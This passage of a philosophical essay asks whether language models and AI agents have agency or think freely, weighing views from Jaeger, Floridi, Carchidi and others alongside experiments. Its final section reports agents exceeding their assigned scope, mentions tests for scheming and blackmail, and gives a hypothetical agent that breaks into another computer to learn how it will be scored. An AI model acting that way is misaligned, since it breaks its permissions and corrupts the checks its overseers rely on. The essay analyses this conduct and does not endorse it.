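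- *Class II* systems transform the input in a way that nobody can simply reverse, and may keep some memory of earlier inputs. The output is R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t), and the rule T stays the same.
- *Class III* systems also change the rule itself as a result of their own past activity.

Being in Class III is necessary for agency but not sufficient. Kagan and colleagues put the thermostat in Class I, which seems wrong by their own definition, because knowing that the heating is on doesn't tell you whether the room is at 19 degrees or 5. They also list one type of on-off thermostat under Class II. But no ordinary thermostat reaches Class III, which is the result they need.

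A language model is harder to classify. After training, its network is fixed, which suggests Class II. But if a user tells it to write "purple" whenever it means "green", it will do so for the rest of the conversation. One could say that the model has changed its rule, or that it is applying the same rule to a longer text. Similarly, an agentic system that writes notes to itself changes its rule only if the notes count as part of the system rather than its surroundings. Kagan and colleagues wanted a test that wouldn't depend on the observer's point of view, but here the answer depends on where the observer draws the boundary, as Abel and colleagues would have predicted.

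### What is self-maintenance for?

Jaeger and List could agree on every fact about how Voyager works and still disagree about whether it is an agent, because they differ on the importance of self-maintenance. Agency might consist in self-maintenance, so that anything that doesn't act to keep itself going isn't an agent. Or self-maintenance might only be how evolution came to produce agents, in which case engineers could produce them in another way. Chai and Railton favour something like the second view. They think the earliest agents had to be able to secure what they needed to survive, and that intelligence then evolved together with agency, but they don't include survival among the seven capacities they use to describe an agent. *Understanding Artificial Agency* (Dung, 2025) also leaves survival out of its proposed dimensions of agency, which are goal-directedness, autonomy, direct impact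 on the world, long-term planning and acting for reasons.

A hypothetical robot alone on an island charges itself in the sun, shelters from storms and makes new parts from scrap when old ones wear out. It has no language and never thinks about anything. If agency consists in self-maintenance, this robot is a good candidate, since it can fail by a standard that concerns its own survival. Jaeger would presumably still say it isn't an agent, because people wrote its program. In that case, he requires more for agency than self-maintenance.

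A second robot on the next island has the same sensors and skills but uses them to repair a lighthouse, and a visiting crew repairs the robot. If agency consists in self-maintenance, only the first robot is an agent, but if self-maintenance is only part of the history of agency, either both robots are agents or neither is. The lighthouse robot doesn't seem to do any less than its neighbour. It may lack a goal of its own, because the lamp matters to sailors and not to the robot. Self-maintenance therefore seems to matter much more to whose goal a system is pursuing than to whether it is pursuing one.

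A fluent reasoner with no body might run on rented computers, discuss mathematics, pick its own problems and return to the hard ones for months, but do nothing to stay switched on. It wouldn't be an agent on the first view, but it would be on the second if its goals explain what it does. It could affect its surroundings only by what it writes.

The first view looks too narrow if we consider a woman on life support who can move only her eyes and uses them to dictate a memoir. Machines and nurses keep her alive, and the memoir does nothing for her survival. Barandiaran and Almendros say that someone in a nurse's care is a patient, not an agent. That is right about her care, but she is certainly an agent in dictating the memoir. A hunger striker even pursues her goal *by* refusing to maintain herself.

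Barandiaran and Almendros have an answer to such cases, because they count self-sustaining habits as a source of norms alongside metabolism. Someone who writes every day remains a writer by doing so, and this identity gives her norms that go beyond staying alive. This is a good answer, but the reasoner might also have norms of a similar kind if its interest in a problem leads it to do things that sustain the interest.

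An experimenter could look for this by deleting the reasoner's notes on a problem. If the reasoner noticed the gap and took the problem up again, something in the system would be sustaining the interest. If the project ended until an engineer restored the file, the interest would have been more the engineer's than the system's. A positive result wouldn't settle the matter, since an engineer could have told the system to restore lost notes, but it would be more relevant than knowing who supplies the system's electricity.

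*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) applies the three conditions to a software agent on a public blockchain, a shared record kept on many computers, but addresses normativity only as an economic precondition. Having to earn the rent for its own server would not give a trading program an interest in running, and unless it already had one, shutting down when the money ran out would not be bad for it. The program would depend on its own activity, as a cell does, but a cell's activity also makes the cell, whereas the rent pays somebody else to look after the server.

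Self-maintenance is the best available explanation of how anything could have goals before there was anyone to assign them, but it is doubtful that every agent must maintain itself. Language models don't maintain themselves, so they aren't agents in the way that bacteria are. They could still be agents in the way that the woman with the memoir is, but only if they had lasting goals that they kept up themselves, beyond following the goal in a prompt.

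### Does intelligence depend on agency?

A bacterium can meet the biological criteria for agency, so meeting them is no evidence that an artificial system thinks rationally or creatively. A system's failure to meet them would be evidence against such thinking only if thinking depended on agency.

Jaeger holds that it does, and so does Kevin Mitchell, who thinks understanding grows out of agency. Jaeger's argument is about relevance. He says algorithms operate in a "small world", where all the information is explicit and every problem is well defined. Organisms live in a large one, where information is scarce, ambiguous and often misleading, and they must first work out what the problem is. A thirsty hiker hears running water and ignores the shapes of the leaves, because water is what she needs. A system with no needs has no such reason to pick out one thing over another. Jaeger concludes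 that algorithms can reason, solve problems and learn in limited ways, but can't set their own goals, use common sense, cope with ambiguity or find new ways of representing what they know.

Needs explain why anything matters to the hiker, but they explain much less about how people judge relevance once they have a question. A mathematician's thirst doesn't help her choose which lemma to try. A doctor who notices that two of her patient's pills shouldn't be taken together is responding to the patient's needs, not her own. If she can pick out what is relevant to someone else, a machine might be able to as well. Jaeger can reply that the doctor knows from her own life what it is to be ill. It isn't obvious that this experience helped her notice the problem with the pills, though it may be why she cares.

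There is also evidence against Jaeger's claim that a purely formal system has no room for double meanings. Barandiaran and Almendros note that language models can explain jokes, though not always well. Jaeger could reply that the models are mimicking the many explanations people have written, but he would have to say in advance what mimicry can't do. Otherwise, the same reply could be used to dismiss any success.

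Chai and Railton connect intelligence with agency without appealing to needs. An agent acts on its expectations, finds out when they are wrong and corrects them. Their example is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself and played better as its developers removed human input. This is a good reason to expect agency to help intelligence, but it doesn't show that intelligence requires agency. Chai and Railton also mention AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. People don't usually consider it an agent, because it takes no actions beyond predicting.

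Luciano Floridi's *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023) describes systems such as ChatGPT as agents without intelligence. According to the abstract of Floridi's lecture *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent* (Moritz College of Law), AI systems now solve problems and shape events without understanding, intention or genuine reasoning, although people used to assume that acting intelligently required being intelligent.

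Barandiaran and Almendros think Floridi has it backwards, and that language models are better understood as collective human intelligence without agency. In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, van Lier rejects the claim that language models lack intelligence and also questions whether they are agents, since an agent should be something that things can be "up to". Part of this dispute is about words. Floridi's agents need only be able to do things without outside control, which Barandiaran and Almendros would call automatic operation. But Floridi also makes the substantive claim that successful action needs no understanding. Jaeger holds that there is no general intelligence without agency, which conflicts with Floridi's claim only if Floridi's systems have the kind of agency Jaeger means. Floridi and Jaeger could both be right that language models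 understand nothing.

Experiments could still count for or against each view. If Jaeger and Mitchell are right, systems without needs will keep missing what matters in unfamiliar situations, however much training they get. Their view would gain support if engineers gave a robot something like a need, such as having to keep its battery charged, and the robot became better at picking out what was relevant in tasks unrelated to the battery. It would lose support if a system with no needs handled new and badly defined problems as well as people do.

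The most useful evidence for Floridi's view would be a system that succeeds at tasks without understanding them. If a system could book a complicated journey but failed when someone changed a detail that any traveller would see was unimportant, it would probably be relying on familiar patterns. Researchers could also vary a system's agency and check whether its intelligence changes. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes three dimensions of agency that are meant to be independent of intelligence: how rigid a system's preferences are, how independently it operates and how long it keeps to a goal. If engineers could change these without affecting how well the system reasons, that would suggest that agency and intelligence are separate, though it wouldn't show that the system has no intelligence.

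Evidence that a system uses an internal picture of the world to decide what to do would count against Floridi's view. Gurnee and Tegmark's findings about places and dates are a start, as is the map that Arghal and colleagues reconstructed, but a system can have such a picture without using it. To show that the system uses the picture, an experimenter would have to alter it and see the system act accordingly. The simple alterations that Arghal and colleagues tried had no such effect. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which reviews research on what such systems understand and represent, describes the evidence from agentic systems as sparse overall.

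## Do language models think freely?

A language model could fail every biological test for agency and still think freely, if it thinks at all, because the marks of free thought don't include metabolism, needs or a body. Its range is enormous, and most of its replies fit the question. The dispute is over whether anything it writes is independent of a stimulus, and whether its replies are appropriate in the way a friend's are. Carchidi thinks neither is true.

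### Productive but unfree

His 2026 paper, *Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled*, argues roughly as follows:

1. A language model produces text only when it receives an input, and it always produces text when it does, unless someone has programmed it not to.
2. What it produces is a function of that input. An observer can identify the input in advance, so nobody has to hunt for a stimulus after the event, as Skinner did.
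3. Its output is appropriate only in the sense that it meets standards people imposed on it. By those standards, a model either functions or malfunctions.
4. So a model has a productive capacity, but it doesn't use that capacity freely.

The third step relies on the history of OpenAI's models. In 2019, GPT-2 did no better than chance on some tasks. Four years later, GPT-4 scored in the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, where its predecessor had scored in the bottom 10%. Carchidi attributes such improvements to people shaping the models for their own purposes, and calls the result "functional appropriateness".

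Carchidi argues that agentic systems only extend a model's productivity, although they can look like a counterexample because they keep working long after a single instruction. He cites a catalogue of eighteen designs, including agents that criticise their own plans, agents that vote on what to do, and agents that gather data to anticipate what the user will want. He argues that in every design the agent serves goals that people can identify, and that its actions trace back to inputs even when time passes in between.

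Carchidi argues that starting an agent with a random input to break this link would not be enough. The agent would still have to use language in ways other people find appropriate, and they would have to judge it as something other than an extension of themselves. In *Rescuing Mind from the Machines* (2025), Carchidi had already rejected Kevin Mitchell's tentative suggestion of adding noise. A cockroach that runs from a puff of air in an unpredictable direction is still running from the puff of air. This is a good reply to the view that noise is enough, since noise can't make a remark appropriate.

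### Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-like social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, is a harder case for him. Agents wrote more than 120,000 posts within days. They discussed forming unions and founded a religion called Crustafarianism.

Carchidi is not impressed by the agents' posts, because people have to register their agents and direct them to post on particular subjects, and a timer called a "heartbeat" periodically prompts the agents to take part. He concludes that the posts are still a function of the agents' surroundings, and are appropriate only because they simulate human social media well.

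This argument is too hasty, because nobody could have predicted Crustafarianism from the directions and the timer. To call it a function of the environment, Carchidi has to read the posts first and then pick out the relevant parts of the environment, which is what Chomsky accused Skinner of doing.

Carchidi could do better than Skinner, though, because researchers can rerun a program. They could save everything the agents received, delete one early post, and run the program again, which would be more informative than counting posts. If the religion appeared only when that post was present, they would have found something close to a stimulus. If it appeared in most runs no matter what they deleted, the models' training would be a better explanation.

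### Does needing an input make everything stimulus-bound?

People also receive input all the time, and input can be necessary to start a process without determining what the process produces. For example, a woman whose alarm clock wakes her every morning might have no waking thoughts until ten without it, but the alarm doesn't control what she thinks about at lunch.

Carchidi argues in his 2024 paper that stimuli elicit human speech but don't cause it, whereas a model's input does cause its output. His main evidence is that a model predictably responds to any input, whatever it is about. But this shows only that the model will respond, and freedom from stimuli depends on what the response is. The friend who asked about the weekend could also expect a reply, but was still surprised to hear about the cello.

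One real difference is that a person can ignore a question, whereas a chatbot responds to every prompt, even if only to refuse. But engineers could easily add the option of not replying, and it's hard to believe that this would make an unfree system free.

The second step needs more care. Write x for the input, θ for the network's fixed connections and r for any random numbers used in sampling. The output is then

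y = f(x, θ, r).

The response is a function of the prompt alone only if θ and r stay the same. Different networks can respond differently to the same prompt, so the prompt doesn't explain the response by itself. If events in a person's brain cause their speech, one could write a similar equation for that person, y = g(x, s), where s is the state of their brain. Carchidi would have to claim that human speech has no cause to deny that such an equation exists, and there is little evidence for that claim.

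The two equations differ in how much the second term changes. A person's experience keeps changing s, but for a chatbot without a memory, only the prompt and the random numbers vary between conversations. This is a good reason to call such a chatbot more stimulus-bound than a person, but a weaker reason to say the same of an agent that consults months of its own notes before it replies.

### A model that runs on its own output

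Engineers could also leave a model running and let it respond only to itself. Suppose it can take in L tokens at a time, and the software drops the oldest token whenever it adds a new one. Someone starts it with a short prompt. Once the model has produced L tokens, nothing is left of the prompt, and the next token depends only on tokens the model produced:

xₜ₊₁ ~ p( · | xₜ₋L₊₁, …, xₜ ).

(The symbol ~ means that the program draws the token at random from these probabilities.)

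Carchidi could say that the prompt set all this in motion. It did, but an alarm clock can also set a person's thoughts in motion. He could instead count the model's own earlier text as the stimulus, but his 2025 article makes that difficult. In it, he objects to calling a person's internal brain state a "stimulus" because the word would lose its psychological meaning. By the same reasoning, a model's last sentence shouldn't automatically count as a stimulus for its next one.

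The first step of the argument would therefore not apply to a model running like this. The model might still not think freely, because its output could become repetitive or nonsensical, and the only way to find out is to try it.

### What models do without a task

Stefan Szeider came close to testing this in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025). He ran agents in a continuous loop, feeding each cycle's output into the next, and gave them a lasting memory but no task. He made 18 runs with six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google.

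The agents' behaviour fell into three patterns. Some planned projects and worked on them over several cycles, some methodically investigated their own thinking, and others built theories about their own nature. Some models followed the same pattern every time he ran them. He also had the models assess this behaviour in themselves and one another, and found stable biases that differed from model to model.

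So models can continue coherently without a task. A system without concerns of its own has to get its topics from somewhere, and here they seem to have come from training. But two of the three patterns are about the agent itself, and the set-up may have encouraged this by describing the system as an agent with a memory and no task, and giving it little else to go on. A person who woke up in an empty room with a note saying she was in an experiment would probably think about the experiment too. Repeating the study with different descriptions would show how much the result depends on them.

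For its system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), a report on the model's testing, Anthropic let two copies of the model talk to each other without a task, giving them little more than an invitation to do as they liked. In 90 to 100% of the conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness or their own existence. Across 200 conversations of 30 turns each, the word "consciousness" appeared in every one, about 96 times on average. The copies typically went on to thank each other profusely and discuss cosmic unity, and many conversations ended in Sanskrit, emoji or near-silence. Even in separate tests where the model had a specific task or role, about 13% of conversations went this way within 50 turns. Anthropic reported that it hadn't intentionally trained the model to do this.

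Nobody had mentioned consciousness, so the topic was stimulus-free in an ordinary sense. But the conversations so often ended up in the same place, which counts against free thought. Old friends also return to favourite subjects, but those subjects vary from one pair of friends to another. Feedback between the copies may explain why the conversations were so alike. If each copy tends slightly to raise the subject and to agree warmly with the message it has just received, each reply strengthens the tendency in the next. A tendency that grew by 10% a turn would be about 17 times as strong after 30 turns.

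Different models can also give surprisingly similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues gave models questions with no single right answer. In one case, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, with sampling settings that allow plenty of variation. The 1,250 answers formed two main groups, the larger comparing time to a river and the smaller to a weaver.

This is better evidence for Carchidi's second step than anything in his own paper, because someone who knows only the question can make a good guess at the answer. Nobody could guess what Skinner's viewer would say in front of the painting. It also suggests that random sampling mostly changes the wording of an idea, and less often the idea itself. But it doesn't show that the models can't think of anything else. People rely on stock phrases too, and a fair comparison would need 1,250 metaphors from people.

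### Who decides what is appropriate?

In the third step of the argument, Carchidi claims that models' replies are appropriate only because people made them so. But adults also correct children's speech for years, and nobody concludes that those children, once grown, speak appropriately only by their parents' standards. How someone learned a skill doesn't settle whether they now use it freely. Carchidi also needs to claim that a model has no purposes of its own in speaking. That may well be true, but it is a claim about agency.

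His 2025 article drew a sympathetic letter in Philosophy Now's *Letters*. The letter's writer agrees that appropriate language use is obscure and hard to reproduce in a machine, and adds that how people learn a second language is obscure in the same way.

Other researchers defend the opposite view without answering Carchidi directly. *Large language models illuminate the mechanistic underpinnings* (2026) claims that language models are the first viable scientific models of the creative aspect of language use, which Chomsky considered a mystery. The commentary offers several hypotheses about how the models work. A large network can represent millions of features, enough to register fine differences between situations. A mechanism called attention picks out the parts of the preceding text that matter for the next word. Producing text one token at a time allows endless new sentences, and training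 with feedback favours the ones that suit the situation.

These mechanisms explain how a response fits its context much better than they explain freedom from stimuli. Attention to the preceding text helps a model answer a question about the weekend, but it doesn't explain why someone on an African plain full of elephants would start talking about Lorca. Carchidi could accept all the hypotheses as an account of functional appropriateness.

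Language models still damage part of his case. McDonough and Carchidi argue that causes can't explain how a speaker regularly picks one of the few fitting sentences out of infinitely many. Language models routinely do this by calculation alone, so a causal process can select fitting sentences from an unlimited range, whether or not people do it the same way.

Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, make the more limited claim that language models let researchers who study meaning deal directly with content words and context, which used to be too difficult. They also dispute a claim that Carchidi (2025) relied on when he called models only "weakly" unbounded. Carchidi argued that models rearrange strings of words without pairing them with meanings, and cited Murphy and colleagues, who found that an OpenAI model failed to represent basic principles of linguistic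 structure.

One of Murphy and colleagues' prompts defines "glart" as both a group of aliens and the act of pleasing, then asks whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald, both professional linguists, weren't sure how to answer. When they tried the prompt on Claude Opus 4.6, it gave the intended answer and noted that it might change if the verb "glart" took its subject and object the other way round.

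They acknowledge that a single prompt proves little, and put more weight on experiments with the networks themselves. In 2018, for example, researchers trained networks to turn statements into questions, and the networks learned a rule based on word order. A 2025 study used the same training data with a different training objective, and its networks learned the rule people use, which is based on sentence structure. Training on strings therefore doesn't prevent a network from learning more than strings. Carchidi's 2026 paper holds that a model would be unfree even if it understood what it wrote, so its argument doesn't depend on this point.

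*Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) takes the simpler position that use is what counts. A five-year-old speaks well without being able to explain what makes a sentence ungrammatical, and some models converse well enough to pass the Turing test. Carchidi would reply that the Turing test hides how the machine relates to its surroundings, which he thinks is what matters. He is right that conversational skill doesn't settle whether speech is free. But Descartes' own test was also conversation, so Carchidi is asking for something Descartes didn't.

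### The unit distance disproof

A mathematical discovery is a good test of whether any evidence could change Carchidi's mind. The mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. In a large square grid with one-unit spacing, most points have 4 neighbours at that distance, so there are about 2n pairs.

A finer grid gives more pairs. If the spacing is a fifth of a unit, two points are one unit apart when the straight-line distance between them is 5 grid steps. A point has 4 such partners along its row and column, and 8 more that are 3 steps away in one direction and 4 in the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². With 12 partners each, n points form about 6n pairs. Well-chosen finer grids improve on this, but Erdős conjectured that the number of pairs could never grow more than slightly faster than n. In 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the conjecture.

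Carchidi accepts that the disproof is correct and new, and classifies it as productivity. He thinks the model probably made many runs, each determined by its input, and one happened to succeed. He adds that even if the model knew its disproof was right, its relation to its input would be the same.

This is a fair reply, because his claim is about how a system relates to its surroundings, not how good its output is. A more accurate thermometer isn't a freer one. But the input explains very little about this output. Mathematicians had known the problem for decades without finding a disproof, so the difference came from the system and how OpenAI ran it.

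A mathematician who solves a problem her supervisor gave her is in a similar position. The supervisor chose her goal but didn't dictate her thoughts, and we would still say she thought freely. Likewise, if the model's search counts as thinking, it isn't unfree just because someone else chose the problem. But the mathematician could have dropped the problem and worked on another, and the disproof is no evidence that the model could have done so.

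Carchidi says a system would count against his view if it used language appropriately and with intent, and if its behaviour were detachable from identifiable stimuli. But somebody builds and switches on every artificial system, so there will always be an earlier human input. If any link to such an input is enough to disqualify a system, no machine could pass, and it's not clear that a person could either, since people receive inputs from parents and teachers.

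A fairer test would compare how predictable a person and an agent are. Researchers could give the same week of messages to a person and to an agent with a long memory, and write down before each reply what they expected it to be and which inputs they expected to control it. If the agent's replies were no easier to predict than the person's, it would be hard to keep calling only the agent stimulus-bound. Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that today's models would be easier to predict, at least on open questions. But being easier to predict would be a difference of degree, and Carchidi claims a difference in kind.

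On present evidence, language models have the range that free thought requires, and their output usually suits the context. They also have some independence from stimuli, though less than the variety of their wording suggests. This amounts to thinking freely only if the models think at all, and neither Carchidi's argument nor these experiments can settle whether they do.

### Agents that go beyond their scope

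In 2026, AI companies reported that some of their agents had exceeded the scope people had assigned them. To many people, it looks as if these agents think for themselves.

Carchidi argues that researchers who test models for "scheming" or "blackmail" are describing malfunctions in language that implies intentions, and that such tests work only because a model can't choose to do otherwise. But "malfunction" covers both a smoke alarm that goes off at random and an agent that gets round a barrier its operators meant it to respect. Unlike the alarm, the agent may respond to a second barrier by looking for another way round, so its behaviour is goal-directed, whether or not it involves intentions.

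When an agent exceeds its scope to reach an assigned goal, that is weak evidence of free thought. Suppose an agent has to pass a test and breaks into another computer to find out how the examiners score it. The agent treats its limits as obstacles, but it is still trying to pass the test. If it instead lost interest in the test and began to wonder whether fish sleep, it would be a much better candidate for free thought.

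Still, finding an unexpected route can take some inventiveness, since nobody listed that route for the agent. Such an agent may consider a wide range of means while its end stays fixed, like the stamp-collecting machine. Researchers could test whether the goal is driving the search by cancelling it partway through in a sealed environment, for instance by telling the agent that the test is over and its score no longer counts. If the agent stops looking for ways out, the goal was probably driving the search. If it goes on exploring things unrelated to the test, pursuit of the original goal would no longer explain its behaviour.
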